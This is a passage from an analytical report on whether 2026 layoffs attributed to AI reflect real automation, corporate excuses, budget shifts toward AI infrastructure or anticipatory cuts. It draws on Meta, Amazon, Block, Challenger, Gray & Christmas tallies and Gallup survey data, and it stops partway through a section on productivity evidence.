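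Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the cuts of 2026. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, said that low rates and intense competition for talent had fueled pandemic hiring, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Low rates let a company borrow to hire people years before a product earns money, and those jobs become harder to justify when rates rise. This fits the layoffs that began in 2022, but it does not explain why Layoffs.fyi's first-quarter total fell for two years and then more than doubled in 2026. Rates could still have added to the pressure on companies with large debts, such as WiseTech.

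The evidence on offshoring is mostly a forecast. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expected companies to quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs, "with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages". RationalFX's prediction about rehiring is so similar that it probably came from Forrester. According to ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*, Forrester also noted that 55% of companies that had cut staff in favor of automation regretted it. This suggests that automation worked less well than managers had hoped, but not that they hired anyone abroad. Telstra was the only AI-linked company in the table with a stated plan to move work abroad.

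### Why a company might prefer to blame AI

*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an argument by the research firm Oxford Economics that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring. A chief executive who blames AI for cutting 4,000 jobs can present the cuts as a strategy rather than admit that the company hired too many people, which was probably the chief executive's own mistake.

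The economist Enrico Moretti told the Financial Times that the AI explanation was "an easy way out" for technology executives who had over-hired, according to SocialTalent's *Tech's Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume*. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution called it "very investor-friendly", according to *AI layoffs or 'AI-washing'?*. Investors may like the explanation less than this suggests, since the Financial Times found that shares of companies citing AI did worse than those of companies giving other reasons.

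Blaming AI also has advantages unrelated to share prices. People interviewed by Quartz said the explanation is hard to disprove and shifts responsibility to a force that seems unstoppable. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, suggested that some companies avoided blaming tariffs because they feared political consequences. She also thought companies were using AI to explain poor results that came from mishandling cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions, Rogelberg reported.

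These arguments show that companies had a motive to blame AI, which is weaker than evidence that a particular company misled anyone. The motive was stronger at some companies than at others. Livspace had an obvious interest in looking innovative rather than short of money. Block had less to hide, because its results were good and Dorsey openly admitted that it had over-hired earlier.

### Oxford Economics and Forrester

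Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), published on January 7, is one of the fullest statements of the excuse view. Its reasoning has four main parts:

1. Employers rarely blamed AI. They cited it for about 55,000 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and cited market and economic conditions for 245,000.
2. Even those 55,000 cuts were few in an economy where 1.5 million to 1.8 million workers lose their jobs every month.
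3. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should have been growing faster. Generally, it was not.
4. Rising unemployment among graduates, which some people attribute to AI, had other likely causes, including a weak job market and a growing supply of graduates.

Oxford Economics concluded that companies were not replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale", and suspected that some were presenting bad news as good. It acknowledged that productivity could change quickly if AI kept improving and companies adopted it widely.

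The first argument soon became much weaker. By July 2026 employers had cited AI for 112,713 of the year's 477,033 announced cuts, about 24%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The increase does not refute the excuse view, because AI's share would also rise if more employers used it as an excuse. But Oxford Economics was inconsistent in using employers' stated reasons to show that AI's role was small while also suspecting that those reasons were misleading.

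The second and third arguments are about whole economies, while the tally covers one industry. Even if AI had caused all 37,638 AI-linked cuts, they would be too few to change national productivity noticeably. Oxford Economics could therefore be right about the economy and RationalFX about technology companies.

Forrester found that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". Gownder said that when Forrester asked such companies whether they had AI that could fully replace the workers, "nine out of 10 times, the answer is no" (Castrillon, 2026, *The Dirty Secret Behind AI Layoffs, According To Forrester*).

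Gownder's remark is useful because it describes what companies told Forrester when asked directly. But he did not say how many companies Forrester asked, and the test is stricter than it needs to be. If AI does 40% of each of ten people's work, it cannot fully replace any of them, but the company may need only six people.

Forrester forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate 6% of American jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. Its main objection is that companies were acting too early.

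Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, made the same objection after reading layoff announcements closely. He told Fortune that companies often said they expected AI to cover the work: "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." WiseTech's phased cuts fit that description better than Livspace's, since Livspace said its agents were already doing the tasks.

### Why the cuts came in 2026

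Over-hiring alone does not explain the timing. Companies did most of their excess hiring by 2022, so something else must explain why they waited until early 2026 to cut the surplus. Weak results cannot be the reason at Block, whose gross profit rose 24% in the fourth quarter of 2025. "I don't think this is about bloat," Ahuja, its chief financial officer, told Estrada.

Good results do not show that a company needs all its employees, though. Fast growth can hide overstaffing, and a profitable company still gains from cutting jobs it doesn't need. Malik noted that Block spent $68.1 million on a party five months before the layoffs, roughly the annual payroll of 200 employees. At the same cost per employee, cutting 4,000 people would save about $1.4 billion a year. Block's operating income in 2025 was $1.71 billion, so savings that large would be tempting with or without AI.

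Amazon's 16,000 cuts in 2026 look like the second half of a plan made the previous year, which would explain their timing without a new cause. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to cut as many as 30,000 jobs. Galetti said in January that some teams had finished their changes in October and others had not.

Several causes can also act together. *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed the technology industry's 2025 job losses to its rapid adoption of AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". A hypothetical company with 100 employees might need only 80, then buy AI tools that reduce the number to 70. If it dismissed 30 people and blamed AI, a tracker would record 30 AI-linked cuts, although AI would explain only ten. A skeptic who blamed over-hiring would be right about the other 20.

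Block's plans allow a rough estimate of this kind. Three weeks before laying off 4,000 people, Block was considering an efficiency push that would have cut up to about 1,000. If that is what it would have done without AI, about a quarter of the layoffs would have happened anyway. The share would be lower if the first plan also depended partly on AI, and higher if Dorsey already wanted a much smaller company and used AI as a reason that employees and investors would accept. Over-hiring alone does not explain why the planned cut quadrupled in three weeks.

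## The view that firms cut staff to pay for AI or in expectation of it

A company may cut staff because of AI even if AI has not taken over their work. It may want to free up money for data centers and chips, or its managers may expect AI to do the work later. Such cuts are neither AI washing in Altman's sense nor, at least at first, displacement.

Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described the financial motive on April 2: "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs." He said technology companies were also replacing people because AI could do some of their coding. He thought AI could not yet replace whole jobs in other industries but was still "costing jobs" there. For the tech industry, which RationalFX counted, his statement therefore supports both the financial explanation and the view that AI is replacing workers.

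### Meta's reasons for its cuts

Meta is the clearest example of a company that attributed layoffs to its spending. It laid off about 8,000 people on May 20, after the tally ended, so the 78,557 figure excludes these cuts, but they are still evidence about why companies cut staff.

In mid-March, Reuters reported that Meta was considering cutting around 20% of its nearly 79,000 employees, according to Tech Brew (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Meta Layoffs Could Save Up To $8B* reported that the aim was partly to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and partly to prepare for AI tools that would reduce the need for staff. In April, Meta settled on 10%. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told employees that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

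Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a staff meeting on April 30 that the company had two major cost centers, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that investing more in one left less money for the other. He denied that employees' use of AI tools was "the thing that's driving layoffs", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*. He also said the cuts had nothing to do with Meta's reorganization into "AI native" teams, Hiru News reported.

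Later reporting by Reuters, quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, contradicts that last claim. According to Reuters, Zuckerberg and other executives devised Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, in January. They expected AI to take over much of the daily work and wanted to shrink many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers. An internal presentation showed teams of three to five people doing work that had taken 10 to 20. The plan called for two rounds of layoffs, in May and November.

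Zuckerberg had a reason to play down automation in April. Employees were already angry that Meta was tracking their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI agents, and a spending problem was probably easier to explain to them than a plan to automate their work.

On May 19, the night before the layoffs, Meta called off planning for the November round. The next day it told staff that it expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees*. Meta's spending plans kept growing after that, so a need for cash can't have been the only factor in how many people it cut.

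Meta also transferred 7,000 employees to new AI groups that week. Gale expected the "flatter" structure and smaller teams to make the company more productive, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Transfers don't reduce payroll, so they fit a change of priorities better than a shortage of money.

### How much of the spending layoffs could cover

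The calculation below uses Meta's free cash flow, which is the cash its operations bring in minus its capital spending. The 2025 figures come from the results Meta (2026) published in January. The 2026 spending figure is the midpoint of the $135 billion to $145 billion range that *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported in October. The savings estimate is from Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, quoted in a reader comment on IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!*.

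| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations, 2025 | $115.8 billion |
| Capital spending, 2025 | $72.2 billion |
| Free cash flow, 2025 | $43.6 billion |
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | $140 billion |
| Increase in capital spending | $67.8 billion |
| Yearly savings from the layoffs | $3 billion |
| Savings as a share of planned capital spending | 2.1% |
| Savings as a share of the increase | 4.4% |

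The savings come to about $375,000 for each of the 8,000 jobs. At that rate, Meta would have to dismiss about 181,000 people to cover the increase in its capital spending, more than twice the 78,865 it employed at the end of 2025.

Other estimates do not change the result much. For the 20% cut, or about 16,000 jobs, JPMorgan estimated savings of up to $6 billion a year and Bank of America up to $8 billion. At Bank of America's figure, which comes to $500,000 per job, 8,000 layoffs would save $4 billion, or 2.9% of planned capital spending. HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* gave the bank's estimate as $7 billion to $8 billion for the cut Meta actually made, but that range seems to be for the 20% cut. Leaving 6,000 open roles unfilled would avoid another $2.25 billion a year in costs at Evercore's rate.

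Meta's layoffs could free very little cash in 2026. Meta (2026) reported severance costs of $1.18 billion in its second-quarter results, published in July. That equals almost five months of the estimated savings. Six days after announcing the cuts, Meta raised both ends of its capital spending forecast by $10 billion, more than it would save in three years by cutting the 8,000 jobs.

Meta had other sources of money. It raised $24.9 billion by issuing long-term debt in the second quarter and held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. It had spent $26.3 billion buying back shares in 2025 and bought none in the first half of 2026. Stopping the buybacks freed almost nine times as much as the layoffs would save in a year.

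### Why small savings can still matter

The savings look much larger next to Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after its capital spending. At the end of April, analysts expected free cash flow of only $2.3 billion for 2026, according to the comment on IEEE ComSoc's article. Another $3 billion would more than double that. Gerut reported that free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter.

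Payroll also reduces profit sooner than capital spending does. A company deducts salaries in full from that year's profit, but it spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, as depreciation. If servers last five years, $15 billion of them reduce profit by $3 billion a year, the same amount Evercore expected Meta to save annually. Meta's depreciation and amortization was $4.1 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Half a year of the estimated savings, $1.5 billion, would offset a little over a third of that increase.

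Meta had promised that its 2026 operating income would exceed the previous year's $83.3 billion. Bank of America thought the 20% staff cut was necessary to reach that target, Asianet Newsable reported.

Even if layoffs pay for few data centers directly, the savings can support a company's borrowing by covering the annual interest. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, $3 billion a year would cover the interest on $60 billion of debt.

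Meta could have protected its cash flow by building less, but the big technology companies were reluctant to do so. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, described their spending plans as "a game of chicken" in a race they felt they must not lose. Payroll was easier to cut, and Meta carried out its layoffs less than a month after announcing them.

Axios' *Meta's efficiency skyrockets, but Wall Street still wary* (2026) reported in March that investors feared Meta's spending would eat into profits. But they did not reward Meta for the layoffs. Its shares slipped on the day it announced them and fell 9% the following week, after it raised its spending forecast. One reason may be that they, like Mahaney, expected Meta to reinvest the savings. Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein had said much the same about the larger plan, according to Roytburg's *Mark Zuckerberg is poised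 to finish what Jack Dorsey started* (2026).

In October, Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading despite the negative free cash flow, because investors focused on revenue growth and the company's new AI tools. The third-quarter results from Meta (2026) also showed a fall in operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, from 40% a year earlier to 20%. Most of that drop came from a $10 billion legal settlement, without which the margin would have been about 35%.

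Meta's figures fit a company using layoffs to limit the damage to its profit and cash flow rather than to fund data centers. The fit is imperfect because Meta was also spending more on some employees. In January it forecast that pay, particularly for technical and AI staff, would be the second-largest cause of higher expenses in 2026.

The financial explanation is stronger for Oracle, which cut a larger share of its staff and had trouble financing its data centers. It applies differently to Atlassian and Pinterest, which are not building data centers at anywhere near Meta's scale. Both said they were moving resources to AI, which could mean hiring different people or paying for computing.

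Computing can be expensive even for a company that builds no data centers. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Rogelberg, 2026). His team works on deep learning, which needs far more computing than most office work, so few other teams would have bills that high. Where they do, replacing people with AI would not yet save money.

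### Cutting before AI can do the work

Many executives have said that they cut jobs because of what they expected from AI. In December 2025, Harvard Business Review surveyed more than 1,000 executives at companies around the world. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*, they answered as follows:

- More than 600, or about 60%, had made layoffs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do.
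- 29% had hired fewer people for the same reason.
- 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they had actually put to use.

These answers are good evidence that anticipatory cuts were common, since executives have little reason to invent such an unflattering motive. But the 60% and the 2% are not directly comparable, because the first figure covers layoffs of any size and the second only large ones. Working AI could therefore still have caused many small layoffs. The survey also counts executives rather than jobs, so an executive who dismissed five people has the same weight as one who dismissed 5,000, and the results cannot be used to divide up RationalFX's 37,638 cuts.

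Other evidence makes it plausible that firms are cutting staff in expectation of AI. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that 67% of companies were still mainly planning or testing AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Investor's Business Daily that many organizations were "rushing to reduce headcount" before they saw gains from their AI investments.

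Managers who expect an AI tool to be ready in six months may cut staff early rather than keep paying them until then. Managers may also cut early to force the remaining employees to use AI, since a team that shrinks from 15 people to 5 must automate some of its work or stop doing it. There is little direct evidence of this second motive. Project OT comes closest, because Meta set the size of its future teams before it knew whether AI would let those teams keep up.

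Some companies may also be cutting staff because their rivals are, with no particular AI tool in mind. Shmulik warned in March that if Meta succeeded, other companies would rush to copy it with "half-formed strategies". Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, thought this was already happening: "They are doing it because the others are doing it."

A researcher writing for Fortune (2026) argued that layoffs that companies attribute to AI make employees dislike the technology, which cancels out the expected productivity gains. Angelo (2026) reported that a Gartner survey of 350 executives at large companies found no link between workforce reductions and higher returns.

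### Why "attributed to AI" is ambiguous

RationalFX's tally counts a cut made to pay for AI as AI-linked, but a study of displacement would exclude it. The table shows which possible causes each approach would count. The entries for RationalFX are based on how it treated companies such as Oracle and WiseTech.

| Reason for the cut | Would it have happened without AI? | AI-linked in the tally? | Displacement? |
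|---|---|---|---|
| AI has taken over the work | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company wants money for AI | No | Yes | No |
| Managers expect AI to do the work later | No | Yes | Not yet |
| The company uses AI as an excuse | Yes | Yes, if RationalFX accepts the excuse | No |

Oracle, Atlassian and Pinterest, where a shift of resources toward AI is a leading explanation for the layoffs, account for 27,529 of the 37,638 AI-linked cuts, or 73%. Without them, the AI-linked share of all 78,557 layoffs would fall from 47.9% to 12.9%. The lower figure is not an estimate of how many jobs AI replaced, because coding tools may have replaced some of Oracle's developers, and the remaining cuts include Telstra's and those WiseTech had only planned.

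RationalFX did not link Amazon's 16,000 cuts to AI, but Amazon was under similar financial pressure. IEEE ComSoc's commenter noted that the company's free cash flow fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026.

TradingPlatforms used the AI label just as broadly. It called AI-related restructuring the main driver of the layoffs, though its research lead said in June that companies were reorganizing teams around "the expectation that AI can take on an increasing share of work", according to HR Dive.

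Whether layoffs made in expectation of AI count as displacement can depend on when researchers study them. If a company dismisses support workers before its chatbot is ready, a study the following month would find no displacement. A later study could count the same layoffs as displacement if the chatbot worked, but not if it failed and the company hired replacements.

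## Whether a company's stated reason shows the cause

RationalFX had to rely largely on companies' own explanations to decide which layoffs to link to AI. Those explanations are evidence, but companies word them with investors and employees in mind, and often give one reason for a decision that had several. Amazon's statements, for example, support more than one way of classifying its cuts.

### Amazon's 16,000 cuts

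Amazon described the 16,000 cuts as "additional organizational changes" in a message to employees on January 28, 2026, and said they were meant to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy (Amazon, 2026). *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* reports that they completed the largest workforce reduction in the company's history (Soper and Bishop, 2026).

Seven months earlier, in a June 2025 memo, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company would need fewer employees in some existing roles and more in new kinds of work, GeekWire reported. He was unsure of the net effect over time, but expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce within a few years. Jassy said AI agents were already handling coding, analytics and research at Amazon, according to Fortune (2025).

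After the first round of cuts, in October 2025, Jassy talked about management instead. He told investors that Amazon wanted to operate "like the world's largest startup, and that means removing layers", CIO Dive reported. The publication traced all 30,000 cuts to a cultural shift that began in 2024, when Jassy called for a flatter organization and faster decisions.

Journalists covering the January announcement emphasized different parts of this history. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) presented Amazon as the latest company to target managers. DW mentioned Amazon's hiring during the pandemic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) also mentioned pandemic hiring, but added that Amazon planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. Financial distress is an unlikely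 cause, since ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) reported that the company was performing very well.

A tracker could reasonably label the same 16,000 cuts in different ways, depending on its rule.

| Rule for an AI link | Evidence | Label for the 16,000 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives AI as the reason for the cuts | Amazon gave organizational reasons | Not AI |
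| The company has said that AI will reduce its workforce | Jassy's memo of June 2025 | AI |
| AI already does the work of the people who lost their jobs | AI agents did some coding, analytics and research, but it is unclear how many of the lost jobs involved that work | Unknown |

RationalFX's treatment of the January cuts fits the first rule. TradingPlatforms' relabeling of them by July fits the second.

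Jassy began flattening the organization before he wrote the memo, which gives some support to Amazon's explanation. But the memo also gave managers a reason to cut more deeply, and they could have described the extra cuts as removing layers. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know how many of the 16,000 jobs Amazon would have kept if it had expected nothing from AI, and the company's public statements don't include that number.

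### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns a reason

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most widely used count of employers' stated reasons for layoffs. It categorizes layoff announcements using data from state labor departments, according to CME Group. *Fortune* (2023) reported that the firm first listed AI as a reason in May 2023, when it attributed 3,900 cuts to AI, all in the tech industry. As *Human Resources Director* pointed out, the count records what employers say and does not independently measure the cause of each cut.

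Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for March lists 17 reasons for that month's cuts, including "no reason provided". The totals for these reasons add up to exactly the 60,620 cuts announced, so the firm counts each cut under a single reason. If a company dismisses 100 people partly to save money and partly because it has new AI tools, the firm can't attribute each cut partly to AI.

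Some of the categories describe what a company did without explaining why. The firm put 53,898 cuts, 25% of the total, under restructuring or cost-cutting in the first quarter of 2026. AI could have caused some of these cuts. If it had caused all of them, AI's share of the quarter's cuts would have been 38% instead of 13%.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July includes a case that shows how the firm decides which reason to list for a layoff. The payments company Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. The firm listed AI as the reason for those cuts, although Visa was describing future changes.

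The other case was Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx that eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that misleading. The firm labeled the cuts "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which it uses when an employer blames new technology but only alludes to AI. Montefiore's software may have replaced more human work than Visa's had, but only Visa's cuts are in the AI count.

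The firm also seems to have recorded different reasons for Amazon's two rounds of layoffs. It attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February 2026 combined, too few to include Amazon's 16,000. Restructuring is a more likely label, since Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) lists 20,044 January cuts under that reason. The firm probably counted the 16,000 in full, because it recorded 20,747 cuts in those two months in Washington state, where Amazon is based.

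Challenger, Gray & Christmas cannot have counted all 14,000 of Amazon's October 2025 cuts as restructuring. Its *October Challenger Report* (2025) lists only 7,588 cuts for that reason, compared with 31,039 for AI and 50,437 for cost-cutting. If Challenger counted the October round in full, it probably attributed the cuts to AI or cost-cutting. RationalFX likewise linked the October round to AI but not the January round. Yet Amazon presented the two rounds as parts of the same reorganization.

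### The AI count from January to November 2026

Employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the United States in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. That was 160% more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the November figures.

| Month | Attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
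| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 7.8% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September and October | 5,226 | 87,275 | 6.0% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

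The May figures and the June AI count come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for those months. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the April AI count, though it misstates that month's total as 88,387. The November total comes from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI count for September and October is the yearly total minus the counts for the other months.

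AI became the leading reason in March, but probably only because of Dell. The firm that counted the cuts wrote that Dell accounted for most of the 18,720 technology cuts that month, or more than 9,360. Only AI, with 15,341 cuts, and closings, with 13,931, had totals that large. Closings would be an odd label for Dell, which shrank partly by limiting hiring and not replacing people who left. Unless the firm divided Dell's cuts among several reasons, most of the March AI count probably came from Dell.

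Without Dell's 11,000, the March AI count would be 4,341, or 8.7% of the remaining cuts. Dell cut those jobs over a fiscal year that ended in January, so they are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs in March.

The count peaked in May, when technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, their highest monthly total since August 2024. Financial technology companies announced another 5,731, most of which they attributed to AI. March, April and May together account for 53% of the AI cuts recorded by the end of November.

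Employers then cited AI much less often, and in August it fell to fourth place among the reasons for layoffs. CFi.CN reported that employers attributed more than 16 times as many layoffs to AI in November as in October, so October's figure was at most about 1,300. Layoffs for all reasons were also low in September. The total of 43,281 was the lowest for that month in four years, according to CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026).

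The swings reflect when large employers announced their plans, since AI's ability to do office work cannot have fallen by 97% between May and October. The stated reasons may still be true, because a company can introduce AI tools gradually and then announce all the resulting layoffs on one day. But the timing makes a single month or quarter, such as the one RationalFX covered, a poor guide to how fast AI is replacing people.

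The kinds of companies citing AI also changed. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts in November, so at least 14,043 of that month's AI cuts, or two thirds, came from other industries. Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

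One of those plans, from Procter & Gamble, may account for much of November's AI count. The Ohio-based consumer products company said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these were at Procter & Gamble and were attributed to AI, they could make up as much as three quarters of the AI count, and many of the jobs counted as cut could last for years.

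Part of the rise since 2025 in cuts attributed to AI probably comes from a change in wording, as some employers that would once have blamed "technology" now name AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) reports that employers cited AI for 17,375 cuts in the first nine months of 2025 and "technological updates", which include automation and possibly AI, for another 20,219. In the first quarter of 2026, employers cited AI for 27,645 cuts and technological updates for only 1,353.

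Combining the two categories gives a rough measure of how much this matters. By the end of August 2026, the AI count was 6.7 times as high as in the first nine months of 2025. The combined count for AI and technological updates was at least 3.1 times as high. The vaguer label, "technological updates," therefore explains much, but not all, of the increase. The comparison would miss companies that used to say "restructuring" or "cost-cutting" for the same kind of layoff.

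### What companies gain and lose by naming AI

Andy Challenger thinks that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors but drive away employees and job applicants. He said in July that this was why companies had gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. A company has a reason to exaggerate AI's role if it cares more about its share price, and to hide it if it is struggling to recruit. A count based on stated reasons can therefore be too high or too low.

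The evidence that investors reward companies for blaming layoffs on AI is mixed. CBS News gave the example of Allbirds, a sneaker maker whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a pivot to AI. But Allbirds was changing its business, so the rise does not show that investors reward this explanation for layoffs. The fall in Pinterest's shares and the Financial Times' comparison of companies' stated reasons both suggest that investors do not reward it.

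Share prices after a layoff are hard to interpret because companies often release other news at the same time. Block, for example, announced its layoffs together with its quarterly results and a higher profit forecast. An event study compares a company's share price with what the wider market's movement would have predicted. To isolate the effect of naming AI, it would also need to compare companies that made similar cuts but gave different reasons, and exclude those that published results the same day. Even then, it would measure how investors reacted to the explanation, not whether it was true.

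Stated reasons are more useful when they are specific enough to check. Human Resources Director suggested that if a company can't name the work AI will change, its plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting. By that standard, Livspace's explanation is fairly good, because it named tasks its AI agents were doing. Visa's explanation is weaker, and so is Crypto.com's, which referred to AI integration across the company. A specific explanation can still be incomplete, since a company short of money may automate a few tasks and dismiss far more people than those tasks required.

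A company's statement is more credible in a regulatory filing than in a note to staff because misleading investors in a filing can have legal consequences. Oracle's annual report is such a filing, but Oracle did not say in it how many jobs AI had eliminated.

### What laid-off workers said

Laid-off workers have less reason than executives to please investors, and few of them blame AI. In the first quarter of 2026, the polling company Gallup asked Americans who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation (James and Pendell, 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*).

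Gallup's result is more consistent with the count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas than it seems. That firm counts only announced job cuts, a small fraction of all layoffs. James and Pendell cite an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. The 15,341 cuts that employers attributed to AI that month equal 0.8% of that total, close to Gallup's 1%. The comparison is rough, because discharges include people fired for other reasons and many announced cuts take effect later.

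Gallup's survey is harder to reconcile with RationalFX's share of 47.9% for tech companies. About 13% of the laid-off workers it surveyed had worked in technology. Even if everyone who blamed AI came from that group, they would make up only about 8% of it. Because Gallup rounded its figures, that maximum could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

Several limits make the survey a weak test of the tally, however:

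- Gallup spoke to people who were still unemployed, so it missed those who had already found another job.
- Only 6% of unemployed adults said a layoff was the reason they were out of work. The 1% is a share of that small group, so it may represent very few people.
- One in five had lost their jobs more than a year earlier, before most of the AI-linked layoffs. Oracle's emails went out on the last day of the quarter, too late for most or all of the interviews.
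- People could name only one primary reason, and many mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. James and Pendell acknowledge that AI may have influenced some of those decisions.

Workers also get much of what they know about layoffs from their employers. A former Amazon employee who had read the January message might tell Gallup that the company was removing layers, while a former Block employee might blame AI because Dorsey did. Surveying workers avoids the bias that executives' incentives create, but some workers would still repeat the explanations executives gave them.

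Gallup also found that tech workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it at least monthly. Across all industries, 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people with jobs. That pattern remained after James and Pendell accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff.

One possible explanation is that companies prefer to keep people who use AI. AI would then affect who loses a job without necessarily increasing the number of layoffs. The kind of job could also matter, because some jobs offer few chances to use AI and may have been at greater risk for other reasons.

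### Making employers report AI layoffs

In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. New York State already asks employers about automation on its WARN form.

General layoff figures can mislead readers about AI's effect. A report on AI and jobs by Rep. Foushee's office (2025) listed the 153,074 job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted in October 2025, but employers had attributed about a fifth of them to AI.

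Unlike a tracker, a reporting rule would require every covered employer to answer the same question, including those that never announce their layoffs. Employers would also have less to gain from an explanation that sounds good to investors, because they would be answering a government agency.

The answers would still depend on how the rule defined a layoff caused by AI. If it covered only jobs whose work AI had already taken over, Oracle could leave out workers it laid off to free up money for data centers, and WiseTech could leave out those it expected AI to replace later. If it covered any layoff in which AI played a part, both companies might have to report nearly all their cuts. Amazon could plausibly report none of its 16,000 layoffs under the first definition and all of them under the second.

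A yes-or-no question on a WARN form would reveal even less. An employer that dismissed 500 people and automated the work of 20 could answer yes, and the form would not show which 20. It would also leave out workers abroad, who made up most of Oracle's layoffs, and jobs a company eliminated by not hiring.

Employers may also avoid naming AI if doing so creates obligations. If Montefiore agreed that AI had replaced its nurses, its new contract would require it to meet with union leaders. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulations take shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

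A rule could reduce these problems by asking employers which tasks AI had taken over, when it started doing them and how many people used to do them, instead of asking for the cause of the layoffs. A second report a year later would be especially useful for layoffs made in expectation of AI. By then, employers would know whether AI was doing the work or they had hired people to do it again.

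## Whether AI had raised productivity enough by early 2026

If AI had taken over the work of tens of thousands of people by March 2026, the companies that laid them off should have been able to produce as much as before with fewer employees. Few companies publish figures that would show this, so researchers have asked executives how AI affected their firms and measured how much more developers and support staff get done with AI tools. The executives reported very small gains, but some developers were producing at least 20% more code.

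### What executives reported at the end of 2025

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected employment and productivity (sales per employee) at each executive's firm over the past three years, and what effects the executive expected over the next three.

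Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, collected 748 responses over roughly the same months, mostly from chief financial officers. Most came from a quarterly survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Executives estimated AI's effect on output per worker directly, and the researchers also calculated it from two other answers:

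implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

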